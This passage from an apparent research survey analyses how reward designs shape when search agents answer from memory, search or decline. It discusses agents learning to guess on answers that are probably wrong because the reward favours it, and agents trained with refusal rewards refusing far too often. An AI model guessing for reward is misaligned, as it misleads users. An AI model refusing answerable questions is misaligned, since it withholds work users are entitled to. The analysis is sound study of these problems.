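A single label for a whole question covers every fact the model needs to recall. Suppose the question is who was US president when Citibank was founded, and a model gives the right founding year 20% of the time and can name the president in a given year 90% of the time. Ignoring wrong years that happen to lead to James Madison, it answers the full question correctly 18% of the time. With eight samples, a rule that requires at least one correct answer labels the question "known" 80% of the time. Requiring at least two lowers this to 44%, and requiring at least half lowers it to 4%. Neither "known" nor "unknown" is right for both steps, since the agent should look up the year and recall the president.

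Multi-step questions also make a model appear to know less than it does. MuSiQue questions have up to four steps. A model that recalls each of four facts 80% of the time will get all four right only 41% of the time, which is below AdaSearch's usual threshold. A "no" label is then correct for the whole question, but it doesn't indicate which of the four facts the agent should look up.

Chen and colleagues argue that AKBE can learn this distinction from the correct attempt with the fewest searches, because each search in it shows where the model lacked knowledge. This works if the agent knew the facts it didn't look up. But that attempt, chosen from 16, is also the one most likely to contain a lucky guess at an intermediate fact. The step-level methods test each step separately, but they usually have no reference answer for it.

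### Mistakes that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, any rule that checks its answers against a reference will correctly label the question "unknown", but a rule based only on consistency will not. For example, *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that a question lies within a model's knowledge from the entropy of its responses, a measure of how varied they are. Eight identical answers have the lowest possible entropy, whether they are right or wrong.

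Consistency carries some information about accuracy. The curve from Sun and colleagues shows that accuracy generally falls as a model's uncertainty rises. But the curve gives every state the average accuracy of states with similar uncertainty. Suppose a model is similarly confident in 100 states, but always right in 85 of them and always wrong in the other 15. Even a curve that fit the averages perfectly would assign a reliability of 0.85 to all 100, including the 15 where the agent most needs to search.

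Training can make this problem worse, because reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more consistent too.

KbPO's measure of semantic stability has a further weakness: it compares embeddings instead of checking whether answers agree. If a model is asked when Citibank was founded, "1812" and "1815" are different answers, but an embedding model may well place them close together. The measure could therefore rate five conflicting years as stable. The effect is limited because KbPO's reward does not use semantic stability.

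### A yes-or-no label or a probability

A yes-or-no label matches the agent's choice to search or not, but solve rates don't fall neatly into two groups. Among AKBE's known questions, about as many had two or three right answers out of eight as had only one. In AdaSearch, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered recall sharply, which suggests that the model usually, but not reliably, answered many training questions correctly.

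A fixed threshold also ignores how well the agent would do with a search. Let p be the chance of a right answer from memory, s the chance with search, and c the cost of searching as a fraction of the value of a right answer. If wrong answers are worth nothing, the agent should answer from memory when

p > s − c

With c at 0.05 and s at 0.70, answering from memory is better only if p is above 0.65. If search works only 40% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.35. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would therefore make the agent guess too often in the first case and search too often in the second. Lucky guesses don't need special treatment in this framework. A coin flip is right half the time, and the agent should search if that would improve its chances by more than c.

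SAAS and AKBE sample attempts both with and without search, so they already have the data to compare the two success rates, but they discard most of it. If one of eight attempts is right without search and all 16 are right with it, AKBE has the model imitate the correct attempt that didn't search. SAAS labels a question NoSearch if two of four attempts are right without search and all four are right with it. Comparing the success rates would favour searching in both cases.

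Some methods keep part of this information. The teacher in KbSD receives the share of right answers as a number, but a threshold still determines which behaviour it should demonstrate (Feng et al.). The step scores and Search-G1 use graded estimates directly in the reward.

Eight samples give only a rough estimate of p, with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, and four samples give one of up to 25. But training a model to state its own probability doesn't require an accurate estimate for each question. The model could state a confidence q, then answer once from memory and earn

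1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this reward is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for stating 0 and 0.30 for stating 1.

Lin and colleagues list measures of uncertainty finer than a yes-or-no verdict as future work for AdaSearch. These would let users set their own confidence thresholds without training a separate agent for each. A medical service could search whenever the model's confidence was below 95%, and a trivia game only when it was below 60%. The confidence would still depend on accurate marking, since a rejected right answer or an outdated reference changes y just as it changes a yes-or-no label.

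## Do these rewards teach self-knowledge or guessing?

Most of these rewards teach an agent to compare its chance of being right from memory with its chance after a search, which is different from knowing whether it knows the answer. When search often fails, the agent can get the most reward by guessing from memory, even if the guess is probably wrong. GRPO worsens this problem because its scaling can favour guessing even where the reward itself favours a search. Studies of confidence in other agents suggest that better calibration helps, but an agent also needs to know how much a search is likely to improve its chance of being right.

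### When answering from memory pays

The simplest case is naive shaping, which gives a right answer 1 minus λ for each search and a wrong answer 0. Let p be the chance of being right from memory and q the chance of being right after one search. Answering from memory earns p on average, and searching earns q(1 − λ), so the agent should skip the search when

p > q(1 − λ)

Suppose that searching gives the right answer to the Citibank question only 40% of the time, and that λ is 0.05. The break-even point is then 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. A model that correctly names James Madison in 39% of its attempts from memory earns more reward by guessing, even though it is wrong 61% of the time. If searching worked 90% of the time, the break-even point would be 85.5%, and the same model would earn more reward by searching.

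If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, as it may have in Tang and colleagues' collapsed run, the break-even point would be q − λ. The agent would then have no reason to search when q is below λ, however little it remembered.

An obvious remedy is to punish wrong answers. If every wrong answer costs c, answering from memory earns p − c(1 − p) and searching earns q(1 − λ) − c(1 − q). The agent should now skip the search when

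p > q(1 − λ/(1 + c))

In the Citibank example, the break-even point rises from 38% to 39% if the penalty c is 1, and to 39.8% if c is 9. It never exceeds 40%, because the penalty is the same for a failed search as for a failed guess. A larger penalty makes the reward lost by searching matter less, but the agent still only has to work out whether guessing or searching is better, and both may be bad options.

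Under IKEA's reward, answering from memory earns 1.6p on average and searching once earns 1.4q + 0.05(1 − q), so the agent should answer from memory when

p > (1.35q + 0.05) / 1.6

If q is 40%, this gives 36.9%, slightly below the figure for naive shaping. The small reward for trying a search matters more when search rarely works. When q is below 20%, the break-even point is higher than q, so the agent should search even if its memory is slightly more reliable than search. With the smaller bonus of 0.2 from Lin and colleagues' retest, this happens whenever q is below 43%.

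When neither memory nor search can produce the answer, naive shaping gives no reward whether or not the agent searches, while IKEA still rewards searching. This fits the results on CoCoNot's unanswerable questions, where the agent trained with naive shaping searched less than half the time and the one trained with IKEA's reward almost always searched.

AdaSearch instead sets a fixed threshold for answering from memory, a solve rate of at least 50%, regardless of how well search would do. The table below compares the three rules, using the accuracy of the 3B Qwen version of Search-R1 as a rough estimate of q. The last three columns give the minimum chance of being right that the agent should have before it answers from memory.

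| Question set | Accuracy with search | Naive shaping | IKEA | AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 50% |
| NQ | 42.7% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 36.9% | 35.1% | 34.3% | 50% |
| MuSiQue | 16.1% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50% |

These are averages, and q varies a lot between questions in the same set. Many multi-hop questions also need more than one search, which lowers the figures for naive shaping and IKEA. Still, on MuSiQue, both of those rewards favour an answer from memory that has about one chance in six of being right, while AdaSearch does not.

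Decision shaping falls between the two approaches. Its bonus of 0.5 for the labelled decision moves the break-even point to q − 0.5 on questions labelled "known" and to q + 0.5 on the rest. If q is 40%, the agent should answer every "known" question from memory, even one it never gets right, so a wrong label does a lot of damage. With a bonus of 0.1, the break-even points are 30% and 50%, which may be why the smaller bonus gave better accuracy.

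### Why an absolute standard needs a way to decline

AdaSearch's standard applies only to memory. After a "no", the agent searches and then has to answer, even if the evidence is weak. On MuSiQue, its final answers are right 14.4% of the time.

A penalty for wrong answers does set an absolute standard if the agent can decline to answer and earn 0. Answering from memory then beats declining only if p − c(1 − p) is positive, which means that

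p > c / (1 + c)

With c at 1, the agent needs to be at least 50% sure, and with c at 9, at least 90%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) defines the task so that an agent ends with either an answer or a refusal such as "not enough information".

Searching is also safer for an agent that can decline to answer, because it can stop without risking a wrong answer when it finds nothing useful. If it always recognises a failed search, searching earns q(1 − λ) and never incurs the penalty. In the Citibank example with c at 1, this raises the break-even point for answering from memory from 39% to 69%. Real agents won't recognise every failed search, so their break-even point would lie between those two figures.

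*BAPO*, from January 2026, shows how hard it is to reward refusals without encouraging too many. Ordinary training seems to discourage refusals. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", an untrained 7B model gave that answer to 15 of 80 questions, and a version trained on correct answers gave it to only 3. BAPO therefore adds 0.5 to the reward for "I don't know", but only if none of the eight rollouts for the question is right.

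Whether refusing brings more expected reward than answering depends partly on what the other rollouts do. If the other seven all try to answer, refusing is better only when an attempt has less than about a 15% chance of being right, because one success among the seven cancels the reward for refusing. If the other seven all refuse, nothing can cancel that reward, and refusing is better up to a 50% chance. Refusing therefore becomes safer as the agent does it more often, which can lead it to refuse even more.

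BAPO has two safeguards against this. Early in training, it rewards refusals only when they make up less than 5% of responses. Later, it withholds the reward on questions where the rollouts give many different answers, which it treats as a sign that the model is still exploring. Without either safeguard, a 3B agent refused 35.2% of questions instead of 16.8%, and its accuracy dropped from 44.8% to 37.8%. When every refusal received a reward of 0.5, the agent refused 53.1% of questions.

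A 7B agent trained with BAPO answers 50.5% of all questions correctly, about one percentage point less than a baseline agent trained the same way without the extra reward. When it does answer, it is right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. The baseline failed about 77% of the questions that the BAPO agent refused, even with five attempts. It failed 48% of all questions in a single attempt, so the refusals are clearly better than random.

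### What GRPO's scaling does to the break-even point

The calculations so far assume that training follows the average reward. But GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which can change what the agent learns.

Take a question that every rollout answers correctly. Under naive shaping, a rollout with nᵢ searches earns 1 − λnᵢ. If the rollouts average n̄ searches with a standard deviation of σ, the rewards have a standard deviation of λσ, and the advantage is

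Aᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / σ

The penalty λ has cancelled out. If two of eight rollouts make no search, four make one and two make two, their advantages are +1.41, 0 and −1.41, whether λ is 0.05 or 0.0005. (Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a penalty would fade only if it were about that small.)

The penalty has much less influence when some answers are wrong than when all are right. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and two of those four searched once. With λ at 0.05, the advantage of the right rollouts that did not search is only 0.10 higher than that of the two that did. If all eight are right and half of them searched, the difference is 2.

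The extra force helps when the model reliably knows the answer, but it causes trouble when search is reliable and memory is only fairly good. Suppose search always leads to the right answer, and one of eight rollouts skips it. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if its answer is right, even though the other seven are right too, and −2.65 if its answer is wrong. On average, training therefore favors skipping the search whenever p, the chance that the model is right without searching, is above 50%, although the reward alone favors it only above 95%.

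The figure rises as more rollouts skip the search, reaching about 74% when half do. But a question that the model answers correctly from memory 80% of the time would always push it towards skipping the search, even though searching would never fail. The effect weakens when search is less reliable, because fewer groups contain only correct answers. R1-Searcher++ largely avoids the effect by scaling rewards across a whole batch.

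Right answers also get a large advantage when they are rare. If k of G rollouts are right and searching has no penalty, each right one has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). When one of eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. When seven of eight are right, each right one gets only +0.38, a seventh as much.

This doesn't favour guessing in itself, because a lone successful search gets the same boost. But if seven rollouts search and fail while one guesses correctly, the update moves strongly towards guessing. If all eight guess and only one is right, the update has no direct effect on the decision to search. It reinforces whatever the correct rollout wrote, which may include a false recollection that happened to lead to the right answer.

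The AdaSearch experiments allow a rough check on whether agents guess more than their reward justifies. Suppose an agent has probability p of being right if it guesses and q if it searches n times, and each search removes a fraction λ of the reward for a correct answer. An agent that followed naive shaping's reward perfectly would guess only if p were above q(1 − nλ), so its accuracy would be at least 1 − nλ times that of always searching. Search-R1 had an accuracy of 38.1% with an average of 1.64 searches, which puts the minimum at about 35%. The agent trained with naive shaping scored 33.2%, slightly below that minimum.

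The gap is small and has other possible causes, such as the mismatch between training and test questions, or less practice at searching. The results with a heavier penalty are stronger evidence. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the break-even point for one search from 95% to 75% of q, which should cause much more guessing. Yet accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, which again suggests that scaling had already made the small penalty act like a large one.

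Scaling may also explain why precision was nine points higher with IKEA's reward than with naive shaping in the same experiments. With q at 40%, the two rewards' break-even points differ by only about two percentage points, but when every answer is wrong, scaling magnifies IKEA's small reward for trying a search.

### Giving less weight to unsure answers

One way to deal with lucky guesses is to reduce their influence on training. In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) halve a rollout's weight in the update when the search agent's uncertainty about its final answer exceeds a threshold. Like Sun and colleagues, they measure uncertainty by the average negative log-probability of the tokens.

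After each training update, the code checks how many recent answers exceeded the threshold and adjusts it so that about 25% do in the long run. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that sets thresholds to achieve a chosen error rate. Zhu and colleagues say that the weighting keeps the model from learning to guess. With it, an unsure guess that is right when seven other rollouts are wrong has an effective advantage of 1.32 instead of 2.65.

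However, the weighting also halves the effect of unsure answers that are wrong. It therefore slows learning from both right and wrong unsure guesses, but doesn't change how likely a guess must be to succeed before guessing becomes worthwhile. Confident lucky guesses and confident mistakes still count in full. Giving full weight to confident mistakes is probably the more useful part of the design, because the agent then learns more from them than from hesitant ones.

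CAS also varies the number of passages each search returns, adding passages until their combined relevance reaches a set level. This change and the confidence weighting both seem to help. With a 3B model, the full method averages 40.1% exact match, compared with 38.4% without the confidence weighting and 38.9% with a fixed three passages per search. Search-R1 scores 33.6%, so more than half of CAS's lead must come from other differences or from the two changes working together.

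The weighting has to be fairly light. When the threshold marked 40% of answers as unsure, accuracy fell to 36.8%, below the version with no weighting. Without the weighting, the agent also searched more, and less steadily. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to confident agents following false leads and unsure agents searching again to check answers they already have. Zhu and colleagues don't separate questions the model knows from those it doesn't, so the lower search count with the weighting could come from better decisions about whether to search or from fewer repeat searches.

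Zhu and colleagues want to counter the overconfidence that they say grows during reinforcement learning. For this they cite earlier work on training from human feedback, and their main experiments measure accuracy and searches, not calibration. More direct evidence comes from a study of agents that play text games and shop online, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*

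In that study, before training, a 7B model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training on recorded attempts concentrated those probabilities, cutting their average entropy about sixfold, and they no longer usefully predicted success. In two of the three environments, the model was now more certain on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones. This training differed from a search agent's because it partly rewarded copying recorded actions. But the same change in a search agent would undermine CAS's threshold and the step scores from Sun and colleagues, both of which rely on token probabilities.

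### Learning how often it fails

Hathidara mainly wanted the model to state its confidence accurately. At each step, the agent writes an action and then a number from 0 to 100, its estimated chance of eventually completing the task. The reward for a stated confidence c is again 1 − (c − Y)², but Y now indicates whether the whole attempt succeeds.

The largest live experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks. Training ran for 120 updates, each with six attempts at four tasks. Hathidara compared four versions of the confidence reward with a control that rewarded only the correct format.

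The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control stayed at 0.43. None of the versions completed noticeably fewer tasks.

Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer. Training lowered the average to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a calibration error close to zero, even if it couldn't tell successful attempts from failed ones.

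The agent's confidence also became a better predictor of success. In the first three steps of an attempt, the chance that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than one from a failed attempt rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. Random guessing would give 50%. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

But the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, not which attempts at a given task would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four versions was detectably better than the untrained agent at telling them apart. In TextWorld, another text game, the trained agent did get better at this, but only near the start.

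Recognising hard questions would already help a search agent, because it has to decide question by question whether to search. But good calibration, like selectivity, can come from the style of a question, without any check of memory. Hathidara found a similar shortcut in the tests on recorded attempts. In two of the three environments, a simple formula based on step number and output length predicted success about as well as the trained confidence, or better.

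### Confidence does not say whether a search will help

Even perfectly calibrated confidence gives an agent only p, but the agent also needs an estimate of q to decide whether to search. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested how much calibration changes the decision to search when everything else stays the same.

The experiment used 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, and three off-the-shelf models:

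1. Each model answered every question without evidence and stated its confidence.
2. It then answered again after each of three fixed batches of passages, which mixed useful evidence with distracting material.
3. On separate questions, Chhikara fitted a correction that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were actually right.
4. A program then replayed the saved answers twice, once with the original confidence and once with the corrected one.

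In both replays, the program accepted an answer once its confidence reached 70% and otherwise fetched the next batch. If confidence was still below 70% after three batches, it gave no answer. The answers and passages were the same in both replays, so only the confidence scores could change the outcome. Arrows in the table run from original to corrected confidence, and the last column is for a program that always fetches all three batches before answering.

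| Model and questions | Right, of all questions | Right, when it answers | Batches fetched | Right, always three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 46.3% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7% → 78.7% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6% → 28.9% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
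| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 75.9% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7% → 38.8% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

Correcting the confidence made the program fetch more evidence and give far fewer wrong answers in every case. On HotpotQA it also answered more questions correctly. On MuSiQue it answered fewer correctly, because it often declined to answer after fetching all three batches. With Mistral, the most extreme case, the program fetched nearly the maximum amount of evidence and then answered only 7.3% of the MuSiQue questions. It would have got 54.9% of them right if it had always answered after the third batch.

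Part of the problem is that the correction stopped helping as the models received evidence. Chhikara fitted it to answers given without any passages, where it reduced Mistral's calibration error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After three batches of passages, it raised Mistral's error from 15.4 to 23.0 points and slightly worsened the other two models' calibration. A search agent that learns to judge its memory may therefore need to learn separately how far to trust an answer based on passages it has found.

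Low confidence also doesn't mean the next search will help. On average, each new batch of evidence turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. More evidence was therefore usually worth having, but the program's rule used only confidence in the current answer. Chhikara concludes that an agent needs a separate estimate of how useful the next retrieval will be.

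Rewards such as IKEA's roughly account for whether searching helps, since they compare rollouts that searched with rollouts that did not. An agent trained with them can learn that searching tends to help on some kinds of question. But its threshold for answering from memory then depends on the search engine used in training. If someone later connects the agent to a much better search engine, it will keep guessing on questions where a search would now succeed.

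Chhikara's set-up favours search, because every path included passages marked as useful in the dataset. The passages also didn't depend on any query from the model, whereas a search agent has to write its own. The study therefore tests how a program uses confidence rather than how well a trained agent would search.

### Larger models and newer facts

Researchers have mostly tested these rewards on small models. Lin and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and *BAPO* up to 14 billion, and both papers list larger models as an open question. Tests of off-the-shelf models, such as *CIVI*, found that most search selectively, but these tests can't show whether such rewards are the reason.

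Chhikara's results suggest that size alone doesn't produce good calibration. Without evidence, the stated confidence of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B was off by 27.7 and 25.5 percentage points on average. But both models made good use of evidence. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B got 51.6% right from memory and 78.2% after one batch of passages.

Better use of evidence would improve the incentives. Under naive shaping with λ at 0.05, a q of 78.2% puts the break-even point at 74.3%, so a reward that compares memory with search would no longer favour answers that are probably wrong. As q approaches 100%, the break-even point approaches 95%, which is close to an absolute standard. But GRPO's scaling lowers the break-even point most when q is near 100%, so a stronger model trained the same way could still learn to guess on questions that a search would have answered.

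Most of these agents were also trained and tested with the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their scores are weak evidence of how they act when the model confidently remembers an answer that has since changed. An agent that had learned to rely on its memory whenever its confidence was high would skip the search it needed on those questions. Testing this would require mixing questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended with similar questions whose answers have not, then checking whether the agent searches more often when the answer has changed.
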